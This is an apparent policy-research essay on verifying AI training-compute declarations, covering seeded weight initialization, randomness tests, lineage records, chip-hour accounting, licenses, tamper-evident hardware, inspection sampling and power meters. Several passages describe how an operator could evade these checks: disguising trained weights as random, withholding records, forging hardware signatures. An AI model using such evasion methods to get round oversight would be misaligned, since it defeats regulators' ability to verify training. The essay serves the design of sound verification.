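*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes publishing a hash of the starting weights for every run, which prevents the developer from later claiming that the run started from different weights. But trained weights can be hashed too, so the hash doesn't show that the starting weights were random, and the verifier also needs evidence of where they came from.

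### Generating the start from a seed

Shavit's remedy uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series, so if the operator must use a publicly known generator and declare the seed, the verifier can regenerate the weights and compare them with the first checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes this check in a larger protocol, in which the verifier rejects the whole training history if the first checkpoint doesn't match the seed.

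A recorder could generate the start itself:

1. The operator supplies a seed and a description of the model's architecture.
2. An approved program, which the attestation covers, expands the seed into FP32 master weights in protected memory and rounds them to make the BF16 copy.
3. The program sets the step count and both of Adam's moments to zero, and empties the data buffers.
4. The recorder hashes the complete state and signs a record containing the seed, the Merkle root, no parent and zero compute.
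5. The first training job names that root as its parent checkpoint.

Because the program creates every part of the checkpoint, the operator can't pair random BF16 weights with trained master weights. The verifier would accept only this kind of record as the start of a chain. Any other job whose starting weights match no earlier checkpoint would have an unknown parent.

A verifier that distrusts the recorder can repeat the expansion on its own computer, using the 32-byte seed and the architecture. This is much easier than checking training, because a seed has exactly one correct expansion. *SciCheck* points out that two honest training runs from different random starts end at different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct training result to compare against.

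### How much could an operator hide in a seed?

For a given program and architecture, a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different sets of starting weights. The BF16 weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 1.12 trillion bits. Some of those bits are redundant, but even at 4 bits per weight the model takes up 280 billion bits, about a billion times as many as the seed. No known method could compress a trained model into 256 bits.

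The operator could instead try many seeds and keep the best one. By trying 2^40 seeds, about 1.1 trillion, it can find one with a property that only one random start in 2^40 has, which amounts to choosing about 40 bits. For example, it could find a seed that gives 40 particular weights the signs it wants, but the other 70 billion weights would still be random.

Searching for a start that already performs well would take a lot of compute. Testing a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so testing 2^40 starts would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is six times the compute of the entire split run, and the best start found would still be an untrained model.

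The argument assumes that the generator is secure and the program is short. If the generator were weak, the operator might be able to work out a seed that gives some of the weights it wants, but it could still control only 256 bits, or 16 BF16 weights. A long program is more dangerous because it could contain the trained weights and ignore the seed. *Training Witnesses* limits the length of the training function for a similar reason, so that whatever the model learns has to come from the data. A verifier could likewise limit the initialization program to 1 MB, enough for only 500,000 BF16 weights, and prevent it from reading files or using the network.

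An operator might also search for a seed from which honest training would lead to a model it already had. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this is extremely hard. A layer with 8,192 units can be put in about 10^28,500 different orders without changing what the model computes. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of these versions, so the chance of reaching the operator's version is tiny. The argument assumes that the versions are far apart, so it fails for some models. Those with a single linear layer, for instance, reach nearly the same weights from any start.

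### Who should choose the seed?

Letting the operator choose is simplest, because a job can begin without waiting for the verifier. This seems good enough for adding up compute, since the operator would gain so little from a search.

Choi and colleagues restrict the choice by deriving the seed from the training data. If d₁ to dₙ are the items of data and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, then

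s = H( H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₙ) | r )

The developer can vary r to run several experiments on the same data. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated seed, so the developer can't see the starting weights and then design data to push them toward a chosen model. The same seed also sets the order of the data. These features help a verifier who replays training, but they require the dataset to exist before the job starts, which rules out most reinforcement learning.

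If the verifier chooses the seed, the operator can't search through seeds. It can only abandon a job and request another seed, and the verifier will see each request. However, the verifier then knows the starting weights of every model whose architecture it knows. Some developers will object, because Jia and colleagues' defense against thieves assumes that a thief doesn't know the random numbers used in training.

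Both parties can contribute to the seed instead. The operator picks a secret number a and sends its hash to the verifier, the verifier replies with a random number b, and the recorder uses H(a | b) as the seed. Neither party can steer the result, and the verifier doesn't learn the seed unless the operator reveals a. The exchange takes only two short messages, so it is worth doing under a treaty, where a state might worry about even a 40-bit advantage.

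### Why looking random is weaker evidence

Jia and colleagues proposed checking the start without a seed. Developers usually draw a layer's initial weights from a standard distribution, such as a normal distribution with a width that depends on the layer's size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the weights with that distribution. If F(x) is the share of weights that should be below x, and Fₙ(x) is the share that actually is, the test measures the largest gap:

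D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

A large gap in any layer means that the weights probably didn't come from the claimed distribution. The test is very sensitive to ordinary training. At a significance level of 1%, the image classifier ResNet-20 failed after seven updates on average, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The larger ResNet-50 failed after one update. Weights that did come from the claimed distribution can also fail by chance. In a model with 100 independent layers, at least one layer would fail 63% of the time at the 1% level, so a large model needs a stricter significance level.

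This test would catch an operator who simply loaded a trained model, but it checks only the weights' values, not their positions. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes attacks that only rearrange a network's initial weights. On a standard handwritten-digit benchmark, these attacks cut accuracy after training from over 98% to 50% or less. A rearranged matrix contains the same values, so it would pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

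An operator could exploit this by replacing the smallest weight in a trained matrix with the smallest number from a random sample, the second smallest weight with the second smallest number, and so on. The matrix would then have the same distribution as random weights, but its weights would keep their original ranking. Much of what the model had learned would probably survive, and a little more training could repair the damage.

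More elaborate tests would also examine the positions of the weights, but the operator could defeat them by encrypting the trained weights, converting the encrypted bits into normally distributed numbers, and presenting those as the initial weights. Without the key, no practical test could distinguish them from random weights, and the training script could decrypt them in its first step. Regenerating the initial weights from the claimed seed would reveal this immediately, because the operator could not find a seed that produces those numbers.

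Choi and colleagues think statistical checks are loose enough that an attacker could start close to a chosen final model and still pass. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor in certain networks while barely changing the statistical distribution of the weights.

Statistical tests may be more useful after training, as a second check on a declared seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that each seed leaves a fingerprint in a language model. In tests on Qwen-style models, the fingerprint distinguished between seeds and was still present after training on about 10 billion tokens. If a verifier suspected that an operator had swapped in another model during a job, it could check whether the finished model carried the declared seed's fingerprint. But 10 billion tokens is only 1/2,000 of the 20-trillion-token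 job in the earlier example. The check also can't reveal extra training, because a hidden run from the same seed would leave the same fingerprint.

### Getting the same weights on every machine

Regeneration requires an exact match, and ordinary initialization code may not provide one. Many generators update their internal state after each number, so a software update that creates the tensors in a different order changes the weights. Changing the number of chips also changes the weights if each chip runs its own generator for its own shard.

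A counter-based generator avoids this by calculating each number directly from its position:

weight = G(seed, tensor name, row, column)

In the 4×4 matrix used earlier, a chip that holds the first column needs the 1st, 5th, 9th and 13th numbers. It can calculate those four without producing the others, and a chip that holds rows will get the same values. Jia and colleagues mentioned in 2021 that some machine-learning libraries already used counter-based generators. A verifier can also regenerate a single tile and check it against the Merkle root. The operator doesn't have to keep the 980 GB starting checkpoint, since the seed is enough to recreate it.

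Rounding can still cause trouble. One common way to get a normally distributed number z from two uniform ones, u₁ and u₂, is

z = √(−2 ln u₁) × cos(2πu₂)

Two processors may calculate a logarithm or cosine with different last digits, which changes the tile's hash. The approved program should therefore specify every operation exactly, or draw the weights from a uniform distribution, which needs only simple arithmetic. Orthogonal initialization, which makes the rows or columns of each matrix perpendicular, involves longer calculations and needs more care. The verifier also has to keep each approved version of the program, because it may want to check how a chain started years later.

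Some tensors in a new model start at fixed values instead of random ones. Normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a manageable range, usually start with every weight at one, and other tensors start at zero. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counts 98 tensors with fixed starting values and only 50 with random ones in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The approved program can write these constants itself. It should accept only values that a short formula can produce, because an operator could hide trained weights in a large table of supposed constants. As with Adam's zeroed moments, the recorder should ignore matches between constant tiles, or every new model would appear to descend from the first.

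Honest developers also make mistakes with starting checkpoints. Tang and colleagues report that for some Pythia models trained from other seeds, the published starting checkpoint was not the one used in training. A recorder that hashes the starting checkpoint as it creates it would prevent this kind of confusion.

### Starting from a model without records

Many legitimate chains won't begin from random weights. Companies build on open-weight models, few of which are likely to come with training records, and developers will want to keep using models they trained before the scheme began. Nobody can go back and record a finished run, so the verifier has to decide how much compute to attribute to it.

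Suppose a company downloads a model with 70 billion parameters. Its publisher says that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains it with another 2.5 × 10^24:

| Rule for the downloaded model | Charge | Total | New training as a share of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 40% |
| Published compute plus 30% | 8.2 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 31% |
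| Most the publisher's chips could have done (16,384 H100s for 60 days) | 8.4 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 3% |
| Unknown origin | None | At least 2.5 × 10^24, with no maximum | Unknown |

The choice of rule decides whether the model is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It also affects the European Commission's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model. The new training is more than a third of the original compute at the published figure, but not if 30% is added to that figure. A verifier applying both tests should therefore use a high estimate of the original compute for the threshold and a low one for the one-third test, because a high estimate would make the one-third test more lenient.

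Published compute is the most practical basis for a domestic regulator. Many companies use the same few open models, so the regulator could estimate the compute for each one once and publish a list of hashes and charges. It shouldn't accept every publisher's figure unchecked, because an operator could train a model in secret and have a cooperating company release it with a low figure. For small, old models, an error in the charge matters little. Shavit gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and doubling that figure would add only 3% of the European threshold.

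Developers should have to register their own older models by a deadline. Before the scheme starts, each developer could register the hashes of its existing checkpoints and declare the compute used to train them. After that date, the verifier would treat any unregistered model as having an unknown origin. Without a deadline, an operator could keep training on unrecorded chips and claim that each new model was an old one. Some developers might also understate the compute, so the verifier should compare the declarations with the chips each developer had at the time.

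Treating a model's origin as unknown is the safest rule, but it would leave the company in the example with no way to show that its model was below the threshold. Like refusing unrecorded checkpoints, this rule suits a treaty better than ordinary regulation, because under a treaty the publisher might be working for the state that the verifier is checking.

A developer might also copy 60 of a model's 80 layers into a larger network and start the rest from random weights. The verifier should then count all of the old model's training compute, not three-quarters of it, because the 60 layers trained alongside the other 20 for the whole run. A proportional count would also let an operator lower the total by leaving out a few layers. The starting record should name both the seed and the old model. The verifier would check every tile against both, and if any tile matched neither, it would treat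 the network as having an unknown parent.

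## Whether the records are complete and the hardware can be believed

Each lineage record identifies the checkpoint its job loaded, but the record made when that checkpoint was saved can't identify the jobs that will load it later. An operator can therefore split a training run between two clusters, declare the first part, and withhold the records of the second cluster, which finished the run. As with the hidden cluster described earlier, the declared records stay valid, and the training compute they show is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

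The hash chain would expose an operator who altered one of those records or removed one from the middle, but it can't expose a job that no recorder captured or a whole branch that the operator withholds. The verifier can find those only by comparing the chain with information from outside it.

### Counting the records

The protected counter is the simplest check. Baker and colleagues propose that the chip sign its count together with a random number from the verifier, so the operator can't reuse an answer signed before a hidden job. The count should also include records still in progress. If the recorder assigns a number when a job loads its checkpoint, an operator who kills the job before the recorder signs will leave a gap in the numbering.

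The counter must keep its value through a power cut and never decrease. One option is to record each increase by burning fuses, tiny links in the chip that nobody can restore, but a chip could run out of them. A job that saves a checkpoint every 28 minutes would increase the counter nearly 19,000 times a year, so a chip with few fuses would have to count jobs instead of saves.

A counter in the chip also makes log rollback detectable. Suppose the log has reached record 212, and the operator replaces it with last week's copy, which ends at record 200. The old copy is valid, so a recorder that took its position from the log would number its next record 201, and the loss of 12 records would go undetected. The chip's counter would still be at 212, so checking it against the log would show that 12 records are missing.

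Chips without such storage could keep their records in ordinary memory, which is erased when the power goes off, so the verifier has to know that the power stayed on. Baker and colleagues suggest that the system software log the time since it started, or that the verifier give the software a password at startup and ask for it later. A restart would erase the password along with the records. But chips also restart for legitimate reasons, after faults and updates, and Petrie and Aarne's method of counting operations requires a restart between jobs. This approach would work better on a separate component that stays on while the accelerators restart.

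### What a public log adds

A public append-only log keeps evidence of each record outside the operator's control. The recorder sends the record's hash to a log run by someone else, who adds it to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Web browsers rely on similar logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

Anyone with the latest root can check that the log contains a particular record, using a proof of about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, so an operator can't roll the log back or backdate a record to fill a gap. If treaty partners compare roots, the operator also can't show them different histories.

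The log doesn't force the operator to submit records. The recorder could do so by holding each checkpoint until it received a receipt from the log, much as Shavit's chips wait for a server to acknowledge each snapshot. A log outage could then delay training, so the recorder would need to be able to queue a limited number of records. The timing of entries could also show a rival how many jobs a developer runs, though the entries reveal nothing about a model. Publishing one root a day for all the developer's records would hide most of this.

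### Accounting for every chip-hour

Counters and logs can't reveal work done while the recorder was off. Compute accounting can, because it starts from what the chips could have done. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and the verifier examines a period of 30 days:

10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

The operator's records cover 6.5 million chip-hours. The other 700,000, almost 10%, might be idle time, failures or undeclared work. If the chips are H100s running at 50% utilization, as in the earlier examples, each performs about 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP per hour:

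700,000 × 1.78 × 10^18 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about an eighth of the European threshold, so the operator couldn't have secretly trained a model above the threshold from scratch that month. It might have continued training a model that was already close:

| Possible use of the 700,000 chip-hours | Model's total at 50% utilization | Model's total at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model from random weights | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
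| Continuing a recorded model of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^25 |

The verifier should therefore compare the remainder with the room left below the threshold, not with the threshold itself. Remainders also add up, so if the operator left the same remainder every month, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight months at 50% utilization.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the same approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that this last step is difficult for most ways of classifying a chip's work.

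One difficulty is that an operator can make declared jobs look larger than they were. If the verifier doesn't trust the recorded hours, it can work out how many the declared operations should have taken. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

If the records covering 6.5 million chip-hours add up to 10^25 FLOP, that work needed only 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilization. The unexplained total then rises from 700,000 to about 1.6 million chip-hours, enough for 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the operator may have run its jobs at 43% utilization, which is ordinary, and inefficiency cannot be distinguished from hidden work in this calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

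The calculation also depends on knowing how many chips the operator has. If it had 12,000 instead of 10,000, the extra 2,000 would provide another 1.44 million chip-hours, twice the original gap. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because many small sites can now train a model together.

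### Licenses that lapse without records

The expiring licenses described earlier, which Baker and colleagues also propose, can force the operator to hand over its records on time. In one design Ansari discusses, a chip drops to 1% of normal performance when its license expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent.

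The length of the license limits how much work an operator can hide. At 50% utilization, the 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a week, less than a third of the European threshold. In 30 days they could perform 1.28 × 10^25, above the threshold. Weekly licenses would therefore be much safer than monthly ones. The license issuer should also check each chip's counter, or an operator could hand over some records and withhold the rest.

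Whoever issues the licenses can disable the chips by withholding them, and Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one party that power. Baker and colleagues offer a milder version, in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licenses and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would then know about every renewal but couldn't block it. This seems sufficient for lineage records, which only need to show what happened.

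### Signatures from hardware the operator controls

Counters, protected memory and licenses depend on the same firmware and keys as the records, so an operator with a stolen signing key could also forge the counter's value and the response to the verifier's random number.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of current Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines, as SecurityWeek and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported. The 2025 work also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those virtual machines, and the 2026 work let an attacker's virtual machine pass as a trusted one.

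The chipmakers don't promise that their hardware will resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. That leaves a verifier unprotected when the operator owns the servers.

The chipmakers have still done some work on physical attacks. AMD released firmware updates in December 2025 for a different weakness that requires physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that weakness was also out of scope. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These are edge processors, made for use outside data centers, so they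 don't solve the problem for large training runs, but they suggest that chipmakers will build in physical protection when customers ask for it.

Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in existing accelerators. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For now, a valid signature from commercial hardware is good evidence against tampering by a remote attacker but weak evidence against tampering by an operator willing to open its own servers.

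### Enclosures that show or resist tampering

A verifier can put the hardware in a sealed enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying past work, as long as nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. An operator who wants to appear compliant has to avoid leaving signs of tampering. Promises about future use need tamper-responsive hardware, because an operator who has decided to break an agreement openly no longer cares about getting caught. Lineage records describe past work, so the cheaper, tamper-evident enclosure should be enough for them. Licenses meant to stop a chip from working would need the tamper-responsive one.

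Ansari also favors making chips tamper-evident over trying to make them tamper-proof. The paper compares this standard with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors at nuclear sites have to be likely to notice cheating but don't have to make it physically impossible.

Seals can also break by accident. If one in a thousand did so each year, an operator with 100,000 sealed chips would have to explain 100 broken seals a year. The two sides would need a repair procedure, and the verifier would need to distrust the records from any chip whose seal had broken, at least until inspectors had examined the chip.

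### How many chips to inspect

Seals are useful only if someone inspects them. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier picks chips at random and either sends an inspector or has the operator ship them to a neutral site. The operator can first remove sensitive parts such as storage drives. The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering. For a lineage record, the inspector would also compare the chip's counter with the records the operator submitted. Inspecting a single chip used in a hidden job could be enough to expose the whole job.

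Shavit calculates how many chips the verifier has to inspect in each round:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The terms are:

- s: chips to inspect in each round
- p: the desired probability of catching the run
- H: the size of the run, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP one chip can perform per day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the number of chips the operator has
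- f: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- T_m: the number of days between rounds

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives their share of the operator's chips. The expression with e is the chance that one of these chips took a snapshot during the period. The last fraction accounts for a long run passing through several rounds of inspection.

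One row of Shavit's 2023 table covers a hypothetical language model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the European threshold. It assumes H100s at peak speed, a snapshot every ten days on average, and a 90% chance of detection. The figures correspond to a year-long run on 314 chips, with inspections every 30 days:

| Chips the operator has | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
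| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

For 100,000 chips, that is about 64 inspections in each round. A shorter run isn't much easier to hide, because it uses more chips at once. A recorder that logs every save would reduce inspections slightly, to about 730 a year, because every chip in the job would have a recent entry.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. This row would therefore cover the original split run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP but not one that barely crossed the threshold. Halving H would lower the minimum run size covered to about 10^25 FLOP and roughly double the number of inspections.

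The chip counts are also dated. Shavit described 10 million chips as more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023, so the world's stock has probably passed 10 million since then. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips. It also rises as chips get faster, because an operator needs fewer of them for the same run. Shavit estimated that 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

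A worldwide stock several times larger would need a correspondingly larger agency. Under a treaty, the verifier should still pool every firm's chips in one calculation, to guard against the secret runs shared between firms that were described earlier.

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as visits to data centers, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

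### Independent meters

Power meters can monitor chips between inspections without relying on the chips' keys. If P is the chips' power use and E is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then the total over a period is

operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

E is hard to determine because it varies with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the temperature. Baker and colleagues suggest that a reading might give the verifier only several possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was answering questions. The operator would then have to produce results that matched one of them.

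Power meters could support an operator's claim that most of the 700,000 missing chip-hours were idle, because an idle accelerator uses far less power than one in the middle of a training job. They would be less useful for checking a claim that jobs ran inefficiently.

If the verifier's estimate of chip-hours were off by only 5%, the operator in the example could conceal 360,000 chip-hours a month, or about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 6% of the European threshold. The actual error could be much larger, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. Meters are therefore better for detecting a large secret run than a small addition to a declared model.

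The verifier also has to protect the meters. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden cables or generators. The meters can be much simpler than an accelerator, and the two sides can design them together.

### Limiting the scheme to domestic regulation

A verifier can also accept that current hardware is weak and use the records only where forging them would be unusually risky. Petrie and Aarne note that in domestic regulation, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use accelerators. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, and a regulator could compare those figures with the lineage records. Ansari warns that billing data doesn't cover computers a company owns, which is a serious gap when AI developers build their own data centers.

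A company that forged records would need employees to open servers, extract keys and keep quiet afterward. Baker and colleagues count 529 people credited as contributors to Meta's Llama 3 models, a count that may not include data-center staff. Perhaps only a few of them would know about a forgery, but any of those few could report it, and the regulator could question them under oath.

A government that cheats on a treaty can use vetted staff and punish leaks, so this deterrent would be much weaker there.

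### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of recording in confidential virtual machines can accept that the published attacks work and still argue that a regulated company wouldn't risk them, but they need to know whether anyone would notice an attack. To test this, a government laboratory could give a skilled team several months to forge a lineage record on a sealed commercial rack, then place it among 99 untouched racks and send in inspectors who didn't know which was which. The case for using this approach beyond domestic regulation would be much stronger if the inspectors reliably found the forged record, but a treaty shouldn't depend on these signatures if they couldn't.

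Supporters of an added processor expect it to resist attacks that defeat commercial chips, but nobody can test this until someone builds one. One team could then try to extract its keys, and another could try to load a checkpoint, train it and remove the result without the processor recording it. If both teams failed, waiting years for new hardware would be easier to justify. If the first team extracted the keys about as easily as from a commercial processor, the added processor would lose its main advantage. Firmware on existing accelerators would find these tests harder to pass because the verifier also has to trust the rest of the chip.

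People who favor recomputation already assume that an operator can forge signatures, so another broken chip wouldn't change their view. They need to show that their method works on a large training run. In a realistic trial, an operator would train a model on thousands of accelerators with network taps in place and secretly swap in trained weights partway through. Auditors would have to find the swap from the committed hashes and a limited amount of replay, without accusing an operator who ran the same job honestly. If the auditors missed the swap or couldn't reproduce the honest steps exactly, recomputation would have to be combined with hardware that records the job from inside the cluster.
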